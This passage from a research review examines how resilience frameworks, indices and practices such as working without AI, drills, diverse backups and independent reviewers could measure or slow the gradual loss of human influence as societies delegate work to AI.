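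Newer studies have looked at recovery. In *Assessment of community resilience frameworks*, Gu, Dillard and Gerst (2025) compared several common indices with changes in population, employment and life expectancy in 1,716 American counties before and after disasters. More complex indices were not necessarily better. Grouping indicators into domains and then combining the domains, as BRIC does, produced some unintended and puzzling links with the outcomes.

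*Victims of resilience* (2025), a study from Lehigh University, tested whether the SVI predicted which parts of greater New Orleans would regain their population after Katrina. Neighbourhoods with higher vulnerability in 2000 had lost more people by 2010. However, vulnerability and flood depth together explained only 20 per cent of the variation. Changes in five census variables over the same decade, of which home ownership mattered most, explained 82 per cent, but nobody could have known those changes before the storm.

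The Lehigh study also shows that some neighbourhoods looked less vulnerable in 2010 partly because wealthier people had replaced the residents who left, though the displaced residents were not necessarily any safer. An AI index could mislead in the same way. If an agency dismissed everyone who worked poorly without AI, the average skill of its staff would rise, even if too few remained to run the service.

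### A framework for AI risks

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to AI in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. Their framework, SCAF, sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and counts transformative capacity as part of adaptive capacity. They argue that testing an AI model cannot show how much harm it would do, because that also depends on the country where people use it. For example, a model that can help with cyberattacks is more dangerous where hospitals run outdated software.

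The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Its proxies for cyberattacks include the share of people who use the internet (vulnerability), how quickly organisations install security updates (coping capacity), and the supply of future security specialists (adaptive capacity). Gandhi and colleagues found it hard to keep the categories apart. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did nothing, which would separate it cleanly from coping capacity, but decided this would be too hard to measure.

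Researchers tried the framework on Australia using public data. About 31 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of 20 per cent. Only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had trained for a chemical or biological incident in the past year. The value for one indicator was a B minus that Claude gave Australia's response plan after comparing it with a NATO standard.

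Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score. They say their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline, because they had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected the same data for other countries. Some indicators come with their own standard. If the government requires certain security practices and 15 per cent of its bodies follow them, the result is clearly poor. But nobody knows how many software developers a country needs, so it is hard to judge Australia's 1.8 million on GitHub, the 19th-highest number in the world. Much of the other data came from international rankings, and a country can rank near the top even if every country is badly prepared.

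SCAF does not yet cover the slow loss of human influence. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for loss of control over AI but left it out because it was not defined well enough to measure. They suggest chronic over-reliance on AI and the loss of cognitive skills as subjects for future work.

Adding a category would not be enough, because some existing indicators could improve even as disempowerment worsens. Nearly all the examples of transformative capacity involve more use of AI, such as AI-enabled biological monitoring and cyber defence. These may well protect a country from attacks, but a country could raise its score by delegating more of its security to AI, which might leave it with fewer people able to do or check that work. Similarly, tax revenue as a share of the economy is a proxy in SCAF for state capacity, and so for lower vulnerability. If the revenue came mostly from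 a few AI companies, the same figure could mean that the country was becoming more like a rentier state.

### Scoring companies that deploy AI agents

SCAF assesses how well a country could withstand AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to examine how a company that deploys AI agents makes society more or less resilient. This makes the framework more relevant to gradual disempowerment, because companies decide how much an agent may do without approval and how easily a customer can stop it.

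They use 16 indicators. The four for vulnerability include how widely a company's agents are in use, how much autonomy they have, and whether the company presents them as workers or as tools. Coping capacity includes the means to halt an agent and repair the harm it does. Adaptive capacity includes outside testing, public reporting of incidents, and controls that let customers change how agents operate.

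As a trial, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and assigned 142 of them to indicators. They found the most evidence in areas where safety also supports sales, such as security products and tools for verifying an agent's identity. They found less on emergency shutdown obligations, compensation for people harmed, and disclosure of incidents. The documents classed many critical uses as "sensitive", which required staff to report them internally but did not prohibit them. They also described a deliberate move from AI assistants to "digital workers".

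These results describe what Microsoft had published, which may differ from what it does. A company could improve its profile by publishing more documents, or look bad despite good safeguards because it hadn't disclosed them. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify whether Microsoft had implemented the safeguards it disclosed. They also have not yet checked whether different readers would assign the passages to the same indicators.

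They propose testing the indicators against databases of AI incidents, to see whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder ones. That would be a real advance on most disaster indices, but honest companies might do badly because public reporting is itself one of the 16 indicators, and a company that scored well on it would put more incidents into the databases. Incident counts would also miss a slow loss of influence. For example, an AI agent could handle every insurance claim without a recorded failure and still leave customers unable to dispute a decision with a person.

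### An index of human influence over culture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes the Cultural Human Influence Index (C-HII) specifically to track gradual disempowerment. The index would measure how much of a country's or region's culture people still create, choose and share. Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous place to lose influence because it shapes what people want. Unlike someone who loses a job, a person whose values have shifted may not see that there is anything to resist.

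The index is a weighted sum of four sub-indices, each between 0 and 1:

C-HII = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D, where the weights add up to 1.

| Sub-index | Formula | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| Production, P | 1 − Σ αA | A is the share of people's attention that goes to AI-generated work in a field such as music, and α is the field's weight |
| Selection, S | Σ rH / Σ r | H is the share of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight in a given channel, and r is the channel's reach |
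| Participation, R | h / (h + a) | h is the share of social time people spend with each other, and a is the share they spend with AI |
| Diversity, D | min(1, E/E₀) | E is the variety of AI-generated culture, and E₀ is the variety of human culture in the same place |

Sahoo would have citizens' assemblies set the weights, so that experts don't impose one culture's priorities on another, and would reserve places for minorities and indigenous communities. But if AI can change people's values without their noticing, it can also change the values of assembly members, who might then give little weight to things they no longer missed. Sahoo accepts that a community may legitimately choose more AI in its culture, and calls this a tension without a clean solution.

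Two of the sub-indices are ratios, so they can hide a decline. Someone who spends four hours a day with other people and one with an AI companion has a participation score of 0.8. If that falls to one hour with people and 15 minutes with the AI, the score is still 0.8, although the person is far more isolated.

The diversity index has a similar problem. It measures variety as Shannon entropy, which for n equally common languages is log₂ n. If people in a region produce culture in eight languages and AI in two, the index is 1/3. If people then abandon six of their languages, the index rises to a perfect 1. Sahoo recognises that AI could reduce human diversity and says the minimum standard would then need adjusting. It would be simpler to fix E₀ at its value in a chosen year.

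Adding the sub-indices together creates a further problem. Suppose all four have equal weight and stand at 0.9, and one of them then falls to 0.2. The average falls only from 0.9 to 0.73, which might look like a modest decline. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root, gives

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.62.

A cautious regulator might report only the lowest value, 0.2. The best way to combine the values depends on whether one kind of influence can make up for another. Taking an ordinary average means assuming that it can, at a constant rate. That may be reasonable for music and film, but being able to choose a government doesn't make up for being unable to challenge its decisions. The geometric mean penalises an uneven profile, but it works badly with BRIC's scaling, which gives the lowest-ranked place on each variable a score of 0. A single 0 makes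 the whole geometric mean 0.

Sahoo partly avoids the averaging problem by monitoring each sub-index separately. If any of them falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months, regulators must investigate and the companies involved must justify themselves. Sahoo argues that this would keep harmful cultural change from spreading to politics and the economy undetected for longer than the review period. This doesn't hold for slow changes. If the limit is five points a year, a sub-index that loses four points a year can fall from 0.9 to 0.2 in 17 and a half years without triggering that rule. A fixed minimum would catch the decline, but Sahoo proposes one only for diversity and leaves the warning levels for the other sub-indices to the assemblies.

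### What a disempowerment index would need

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* implies, in its account of delegation, that people can keep meaningful influence as long as they hold effective decision rights, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. These conditions suggest what to measure, but the paper also cautions that there is no agreed single scale for measuring society's capacity to control AI. The table gives examples of indicators that could fill SCAF's categories for three levels of society, each of which would need testing.

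| Level | Vulnerability | Coping capacity | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Share of essential services that people can reach only through AI | Share of wrong decisions that people get corrected within a month | Access to free help in contesting automated decisions |
| Organisations | Share of decisions that depend on one AI supplier | Quality of work on randomly chosen tasks without AI | Number of trainees learning to do and check delegated work |
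| Countries | Share of public revenue that depends on neither wages nor household spending | Time the courts need to suspend an unlawful automated system | Share of AI contracts that the government can end at short notice |

Several of these indicators measure what people manage to do. A formal right of appeal is easy to count, but people affected by Robodebt waited a long time for a correction even though the law was on their side. Transformative capacity is the hardest to score because it concerns arrangements that don't exist yet. One rough proxy might be whether a country has ever carried out a major tax or constitutional reform against the wishes of those who benefited from the old system.

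The baseline could be each organisation's own past performance. This would avoid the problem Gandhi and colleagues met in Australia, and it would also show a general decline, which relative scores cannot. But many offices have used AI since 2023 without recording how well their staff worked before it. For them, a baseline measured now would already reflect some of the loss.

To validate the index, researchers would need a separate outcome, measured later. For disasters, Gu, Dillard and colleagues (2025) selected population, employment, evictions and life expectancy, partly because they expected these to respond to damage. The nearest equivalent for human influence may be whether people succeed when they try to change what an AI-run service does. Researchers could score several hundred public agencies on the index, then wait for events such as a court ruling against an automated system or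 a decision to take work back from AI. They would record how long each agency took to comply and whether its service kept working.

The number of complaints would be a poor outcome measure. Suppose one agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and people appeal and win in 300 cases. Another makes 200 wrong decisions, and people win in ten. The second agency looks better on complaints, but appeals correct only 5 per cent of its errors, compared with 30 per cent at the first. To measure the share of errors corrected, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody contested.

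For individuals, the indicator in the table is almost the same as this outcome, so researchers would have to leave that indicator out of the score they were testing to avoid partly predicting the outcome from itself.

Whole countries would be much harder to study. If an index explained 4 per cent of the variation in how quickly institutions corrected a fault, researchers would need almost 200 cases for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. There are only about that many countries, and each would need to have had a comparable fault. Researchers could only test whether the index predicts smaller losses that people can still reverse, because by the time they had recorded permanent disempowerment, nobody would be able to act on the result.

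## Which resilience practices could slow the erosion, and what do they cost?

Ecologists and disaster planners protect resilience by tolerating small disturbances, keeping backups that fail in different ways and rehearsing emergencies. Each practice has a counterpart for AI. Most preserve people's skills or keep a service running, but few preserve people's power to change what an institution does. Several also become more expensive as AI improves, so organisations would probably drop them unless their competitors had to keep them too.

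### Regular practice without AI

The African grasslands that Holling described kept their drought-resistant grasses only while wild herds grazed them in bursts. Making people occasionally work without AI would be a comparable disturbance. It would lower output that day but exercise skills that would otherwise fade.

Park, Kim and Han simulated rules that require people to do some tasks without AI, using an AI with capability 0.9. Average human capability settled at about 0.16 with no rule, 0.31 when people had to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, and 0.53 when they had to do 40 per cent. Unplanned failures had a similar effect in a related simulation, where human capability was 0.13 with perfectly reliable AI and 0.35 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time.

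To estimate the lost output, suppose a worker produces 1 unit a day without AI and g units with it. If the worker spends a share q of days without AI, average daily output is (1 − q)g + q. The fraction of output lost, compared with using AI every day, is q(1 − 1/g). One AI-free day in five therefore cuts average daily output from g to 0.8g + 0.2.

| Share of work without AI | Long-run capability in the simulation | Output lost at g = 1.5 | Output lost at g = 5 |
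|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.22 | 3% | 8% |
| 20% | 0.31 | 7% | 16% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 10% | 24% |
| 40% | 0.53 | 13% | 32% |

The rule gets harder to keep as AI improves. At g = 5, an employer with one AI-free day in five would need 19 per cent more staff to produce as much as a rival without the rule. But the share of output lost cannot exceed the share of days without AI, however good the AI becomes.

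Early studies of generative AI suggest modest values of g. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a trial in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by about 40 per cent, and a study in which customer-support agents using AI resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour. Working without AI one day in five would have reduced output by about 8 per cent in the first case and 3 per cent in the second. Those studies used older AI, so the loss could be larger today.

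Park, Kim and Han put the loss at about 20 per cent of output on practice days, which implies that g is 1.25 and the weekly loss is 4 per cent. That is plausible for people who still have most of their skill. But if output is proportional to capability, people with a capability of 0.31 produce about a third as much as an AI with 0.9, and the weekly loss is 13 per cent. Practice days therefore reduce output more as people lose skill, which is a reason to start early.

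The benefits are less certain than the costs. Park, Kim and Han write that the 20 per cent rule preserves most human capability, but the remaining capability of 0.31 is less than 40 per cent of the starting level in their simulations. Their printed equations predict a worse result. If people delegate everything outside their practice time, a skill survives at a useful level only when the practice share is above β/(α + β). With a learning rate α of 0.05 and a forgetting rate β of 0.03, that threshold is 37.5 per cent, and a 20 per cent rule would leave capability below 0.01. The simulations probably give a better result because AI does only 70 per cent of tasks in them, so people always practise on the rest. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with Δ = 2, doing a fixed 20 per cent of work unaided leaves a skill of 0.11.

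Customers and patients may also be worse off when professionals work without AI to maintain their skills. Trials suggest that AI helps doctors find adenomas in eight more of every 100 colonoscopies on average. At that rate, a hospital that did 200 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients than if it used AI for all of them. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, which would take up their time but put no patient at risk.

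### What airlines do

Pilots have worked with capable automation for decades. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly from trouble.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, including for at least some complete departures and arrivals. But it advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and adds that it is not legally binding. The European regulator, EASA, also encourages manual flying and judged that the problem did not warrant a binding directive. Park, Kim and Han overstate the American advice when they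 describe it as in effect a mandatory practice policy. Only training is compulsory, and it requires American airline pilots to practise manoeuvres such as recovering from a stall or a bounced landing.

Some evidence suggests that practice helps preserve skills. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, describes a simulator study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew an approach by hand more accurately than long-haul pilots. For long-haul pilots, recent practice seemed to matter more than total experience. The two groups fly different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap. The advisory also cites a finding by Puentes that pilots regained up to 75 per cent of their proficiency within five minutes of practice after a break. If other professions are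 similar, short refreshers could restore much of a skill that people once had, though they would not help trainees who never learned it.

Encouragement alone seems to have had limited effect. At three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. Without earlier figures for the same airlines, it is unclear whether encouragement raised that average. RASG-PA reports that some pilots fear punishment if monitoring systems record a less precise flight, and it asks airlines to tolerate more variation from pilots who are practising flying by hand. An office that ranks its staff by speed would similarly discourage them from practising without AI.

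### Backups that fail in different ways

In a pasture with two kinds of grass, one can back up the other only if the same drought doesn't kill both. Ecologists use the term "response diversity" for differences in how components that do the same job react to the same disturbance.

Suppose each of 1,000 public offices has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious AI failure. On average, ten offices fail a year, whether they use different systems or the same one. If the failures are independent, the other 990 or so can lend staff and take over urgent work. If all the offices depend on one model with one flaw, they all fail together about once a century, and none can help the others.

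Buying from several companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same basic design, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking the results against actual failures, because the maker's name is a poor guide to whether models will fail independently.

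Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion. If five programs are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which voting among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. At that rate, the vote in this example would still be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

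Some measures of correlated error between AI models exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But it calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. Two people who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any source of information. The correlation would be more informative if compared with the same figure for independent human forecasters.

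Shared models can also reduce people's influence directly. Someone whom one bank rejects can normally try another, but this helps little if both banks use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that systems with shared components can reject the same people repeatedly. It also describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that sharing one scoring system can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. A single bank has little reason to pay for variety that mainly benefits others.

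Real diversity may require something other than another large AI model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods. If all the agents use the same model, its errors could make the apparent diversification "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends using models from several sources and adding conventional software that follows fixed rules. Human experts could also add diversity if they form their own view before consulting an AI. These alternatives may be less accurate under ordinary conditions, and the gap will probably widen as AI improves.

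### Drills and separable parts

Disaster planners expect some failures whatever they do, so they rehearse the response and try to limit the damage. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the examples of backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting a power grid. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi recommend rehearsing important work with the AI switched off or producing poor results. A drill can also expose dependence on one person. A team that sends every hard case to the same specialist may seem well coordinated until that specialist is away.

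It is hard to measure whether drills improve the response to a real disaster, because the disaster that people rehearsed may never come. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi report figures for workplace training in personal resilience, which is only loosely related to drills. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations soon after training, enough to move an average person ahead of about 60 per cent of untrained colleagues. At later follow-ups the gain was 0.07, enough to move the same person ahead of only 53 per cent. If the benefits of drills fade as fast, an annual exercise would do little for most of the year.

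Drills reduce output less than weekly practice does. Holding them on four of about 250 working days a year lowers annual output by 1.3 per cent at g = 5. Four days is too little practice to maintain a demanding skill in either delegation model, but it is enough to find out whether the written procedure still works, who can follow it and which records are unavailable without the AI.

Dividing a system into separable parts limits how far a failure spreads, as a firebreak does. A tax agency could use separate systems to assess taxes, pay refunds and handle appeals. It could then switch one off, or give its work back to people, without stopping the rest. This would make delegation easier to reverse one step at a time, although the agency would have to pay for some duplication.

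Parts that look separate may still share a weakness. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Similarly, three tax systems running on the same AI model could all stop at once.

Both practices prepare an organisation for interruptions, and gradual disempowerment may not involve any.

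### Who should supervise the AI?

Oversight of AI works as a negative feedback, like the predators that keep the spruce budworm rare in a young forest. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed changing who supervises AI and when, because supervising it can wear down the abilities that supervision requires.

Under the plan, staff would rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and would share long periods of supervision. Organisations would assign oversight only to people with the expertise to judge the AI's work. They would also separate roles so that nobody who benefits from an approval decides whether to give it. For example, a manager with a monthly target for completed cases would not check those cases. Reviewers would sometimes record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation.

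Mitchell and her co-authors have not tested their proposals as a package, but some of the parts have experimental support. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi describe a 199-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that made users think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance. Users also liked these designs less, so a company that sells AI tools has a commercial reason to leave them out.

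Careful review takes more time as AI produces more. If a proper check takes five minutes, one person can review 50 cases in just over four hours. If the AI handles 200 cases a day, checking them all takes almost 17 hours, more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. The organisation must hire reviewers, check only a sample or accept hurried approvals. Checking a random sample of 10 per cent would take under two hours and could show how often the AI errs, but it would leave most errors uncorrected.

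Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers, for example by tracking whether they spend less time on each case while approving just as many. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

People might adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, but it could be harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of a search engine only has to judge a document, whereas the supervisor of an agent has to follow a plan with many steps and authorise actions as they happen. Only long-term studies can show whether people fail to adapt.

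Separating roles protects human influence the most, because a reviewer who gains nothing from approval is freer to refuse. The refusal also has to be binding, unlike the legal advice against Robodebt.

### Policies for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given what AI can do and who has access to it. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against its first effects or remedy the damage afterwards. One of their examples is the loss of control to AI decision-makers:

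- **Avoid:** governments limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, as they require trials for new medicines.
- **Defend:** organisations keep people involved in important decisions, audit the AI's decisions before acting on them and protect whistleblowers.
- **Remedy:** a public agency removes harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers.

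The remedy is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because it would give someone outside an organisation the power to reverse its delegation. It also needs the most preparation. An agency that removed an AI from a benefits office would need people ready to do its work, so the power would be of little use without the practice and drills described above.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating a cycle of three steps: identify risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure the results. They offer their measures as illustrations and make no claims about how well each would work. They point out that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and that the causes of harm from AI are often less direct. If institutions lose capacity during such a delay, the cycle slows down.

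The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides resilience measures into those that resist a shock, those that absorb it, those that help people recover and those that adapt society for next time. For job losses, it suggests monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining and lifelong learning. The report finds little evidence on whether most resilience measures work for AI. Its categories also assume a shock, but an office that gradually stops training staff may never have a clear moment to start absorbing the loss or recovering from it.

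Bengio and colleagues expect individual organisations to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread widely. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for projects to safeguard societal systems, whereas private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but the total doesn't show how much will go to resilience, or how much of that will go to preserving human influence.

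Kulveit and colleagues propose measures aimed more directly at influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important sectors. They could also make democratic processes faster and more representative, and require laws and official decisions to stay understandable to people. Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, since companies would have reason to evade them, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

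One proposal would use more AI to protect people's influence. An AI delegate could represent a citizen in processes too fast or complicated for the citizen to follow. For example, it might win a tax appeal that the citizen could not have prepared. The citizen's influence could therefore grow while their skill continued to shrink. They would then depend on the delegate serving their interests and on whoever supplied it.

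### Which practices could survive competition?

The table shows what each practice preserves and, separately, whether an organisation would have its own reasons to keep it. The last column is a judgement based on the costs above, because nobody has tested these practices against competitors that use AI without restriction.

| Practice | What it mainly preserves | Could one organisation keep it up alone? |
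|---|---|---|
| Weekly work without AI | Skill | Only while AI's advantage is small, or if customers pay for it |
| Occasional drills | Ability to cope with an outage | Yes, where outages are costly |
| A second AI supplier | Continuity of service | Often, because it also limits price rises |
| Backups with independent errors | Continuity, and second chances for people whom one system rejects | Rarely, because others get much of the benefit |
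| Rotation and expert reviewers | Skill and attention | Partly, where errors lead to large losses |
| Binding appeals to an independent person | Influence | Usually needs a law |
| Limits on delegating high-stakes decisions | Influence | Needs common rules |

Suppose the AI fails on 1 per cent of working days, and quarterly drills allow staff to produce 1 unit on those days instead of nothing. The drills then add an average of 0.01 units a day but reduce output by 0.016(g − 1) units a day, which is 0.008 at g = 1.5 and 0.064 at g = 5. A firm that counted only its output would keep the drills at g = 1.5 and drop them at g = 5. Weekly drills would reduce output by 0.1 or 0.8 units a day, more than they would add in either case. Drills are worth far more in a hospital or a power company, where an outage can kill people.

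If a rule requires every firm to adopt a resilience practice, none is put at a disadvantage, because its rivals bear the same cost. American airlines must all train their pilots in manual flying, so none loses business to a rival that saves money by skipping it. A government could similarly require every insurer to test its claims staff without AI. Customers would pay slightly more, but no insurer would gain an advantage by dismissing its experts.

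Public agencies have more freedom than firms to fund these practices, because a tax office has no competitor that can take its work. A government can pay for appeals to a human and regular practice for staff there for as long as voters accept the expense. Rivalry between countries could still reduce this freedom, especially in defence and in industries that trade internationally. Agreements between countries would help, but people must still have enough influence to negotiate and enforce them. Waiting for clear proof of disempowerment could therefore make the most useful rules impossible to pass.

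## Where does resilience theory fail when the stressor is AI?

Ecologists and disaster planners usually know what they want to protect, such as a fish stock or a town, and nobody wants the stressor, such as invasive lampreys or a flood. Neither assumption holds for AI. An institution may thrive while people lose their say in it, and people want most of the changes that weaken them. The governments that ought to respond are also delegating work to AI. Better measurement could fix some of these problems, but others are conflicts over power or values, which measurement can't resolve.

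### A bad state can be resilient

Bad arrangements can be as resilient as good ones. Rocha and colleagues give the example of poverty traps, in which low income, poor education and disease keep people poor despite efforts to help them. In small fisheries, poverty can lead people to overfish. As catches shrink, they turn to more destructive methods, such as fishing with dynamite, which leave them poorer still.

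An economy run by AI could be resilient in the same sense, recovering from every recession and cyberattack while almost nobody influenced what it produced. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, in which elections continue but voters and even politicians have little effect on the main decisions. They compare the future of human culture to the current position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in those cultures have better tools than ever for making and sharing their work, but the cultures remain marginal within modern states.

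The cubic model shows how the usual measures of resilience could mislead. At r = −0.3, the model has one stable state with strong human influence and another with weak influence. Small disturbances fade at a rate of 0.86 in the first and about 2.8 in the second, so an analyst who timed recoveries would rate the disempowered society as more resilient. If society fell from the first state to the second, autocorrelation would drop from 0.43 to about 0.06, which would wrongly suggest that the danger had passed.

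Kulveit and colleagues point out that past oppressive regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime that no longer depended on people might last without meeting those needs, and more resilience would then make matters worse.

Researchers who study social transformation have long raised the related objection that talk of resilient "systems" can hide power and conflicting interests. Rocha and colleagues note that scientists who promote "positive tipping points", such as the rapid spread of electric cars, often ignore the political question of who benefits. A society's ability to transform itself can also serve a minority. By 2019, for example, two-thirds of the countries whose political regimes were changing were becoming less democratic.

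Researchers' findings can depend on where they draw a system's boundary. Some climate scientists doubt that the loss of Arctic summer sea ice is a true tipping point, because it shows no hysteresis. But Rocha and colleagues argue that the loss is irreversible in practice if the system includes the species and human cultures that depend on the ice. Similarly, a housing agency might switch off a faulty AI within a week and count itself fully recovered while tenants the AI wrongly evicted are still homeless.

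Researchers can answer much of this criticism by specifying whose influence must persist. For example, they could measure whether tenants can get a wrong eviction decision overturned within a month, then test whether tenants can still do so after a budget cut or a change of software. The state variable would then be the tenants' influence instead of the agency's output. But someone still has to choose which group's influence to measure. Landlords might prefer evictions to be hard to overturn, and researchers cannot tell from data about appeals whose preference should count.

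### Skilled people without leverage

Practice and drills preserve skill, but they do little to preserve leverage, the ability to withhold something that others need. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. They add that governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

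In rentier states, where this need is weak, citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, warn of a similar effect if governments come to tax AI capital instead of workers. They use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government could raise by taxing labour:

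(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. US workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. With that share and an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling is 46 per cent. If their share fell to 10 per cent, the ceiling would fall below 10 per cent, and a government that spent 40 per cent of national income would have to find about three-quarters of its money elsewhere.

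The comparison with oil states may understate the effect of AI, because those states still need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Norway's democracy has survived oil wealth, but most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can handle resource income, which is easier than surviving after the state stops needing its citizens.

Unlike an oil field, however, AI profits can move abroad. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies avoid tax by transferring their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Many governments might therefore never receive the income that would make them independent of their citizens. They would become poorer and more dependent on AI companies, a different problem from the one in oil states.

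Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use that each government would collect where people use the service. It would apply only to final consumers, so public revenue would still depend partly on household spending. But if most households lived on government payments, the tax would merely return some of the government's own money, and citizens would still have little to withhold.

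Others doubt that institutions will stop needing people. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that even human-level AI does not promise a bureaucracy that runs entirely without people. If that is right, officials will keep some leverage, although the public may not. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AI as a tail risk, unlikely but very damaging, and considers great abundance and freedom possible too.

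### When people want the disturbance

People adopt AI because it helps them, whereas nobody wants an earthquake. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of AI companions, which offer patience and affection that many people cannot easily get from others. Moving houses off a flood plain removes a danger, but limiting what people delegate to AI may also take away benefits such as cheaper services and faster diagnoses.

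The benefits may also arrive before the losses. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Early wage gains would therefore be little evidence of how wages will fare later.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the evidence so far. He told a Harvard audience that people who expect AI to take over society have overestimated how quickly that would happen (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). If they had known five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, he said, they would probably have predicted more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. This is a fair point against confident timetables, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome,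 because the wage model also predicts a good start. Ball accepts that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones.

People may lose power by adapting to AI. A village that adapts to drought by planting hardier crops can keep farming. But suppose tax law becomes so complicated that only AI can follow it, and everyone uses AI to file their returns. By the usual measures, people have adapted well, since returns arrive on time and contain fewer mistakes. But citizens can no longer understand the rules they live under, so they can hardly object to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that parts of culture might also become inaccessible without AI, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

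One way to distinguish useful adaptation from dependence is to ask how hard it would be for people to stop using the AI. An AI that files tax returns is a convenience if people could still file by hand in a weekend, but they have lost the choice to stop if the law requires them to use it.

People's expectations may adapt as well. Suppose human influence I starts at 1 and falls by v a year, while the influence that people expect, E, gradually follows it:

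dE/dt = k(I − E).

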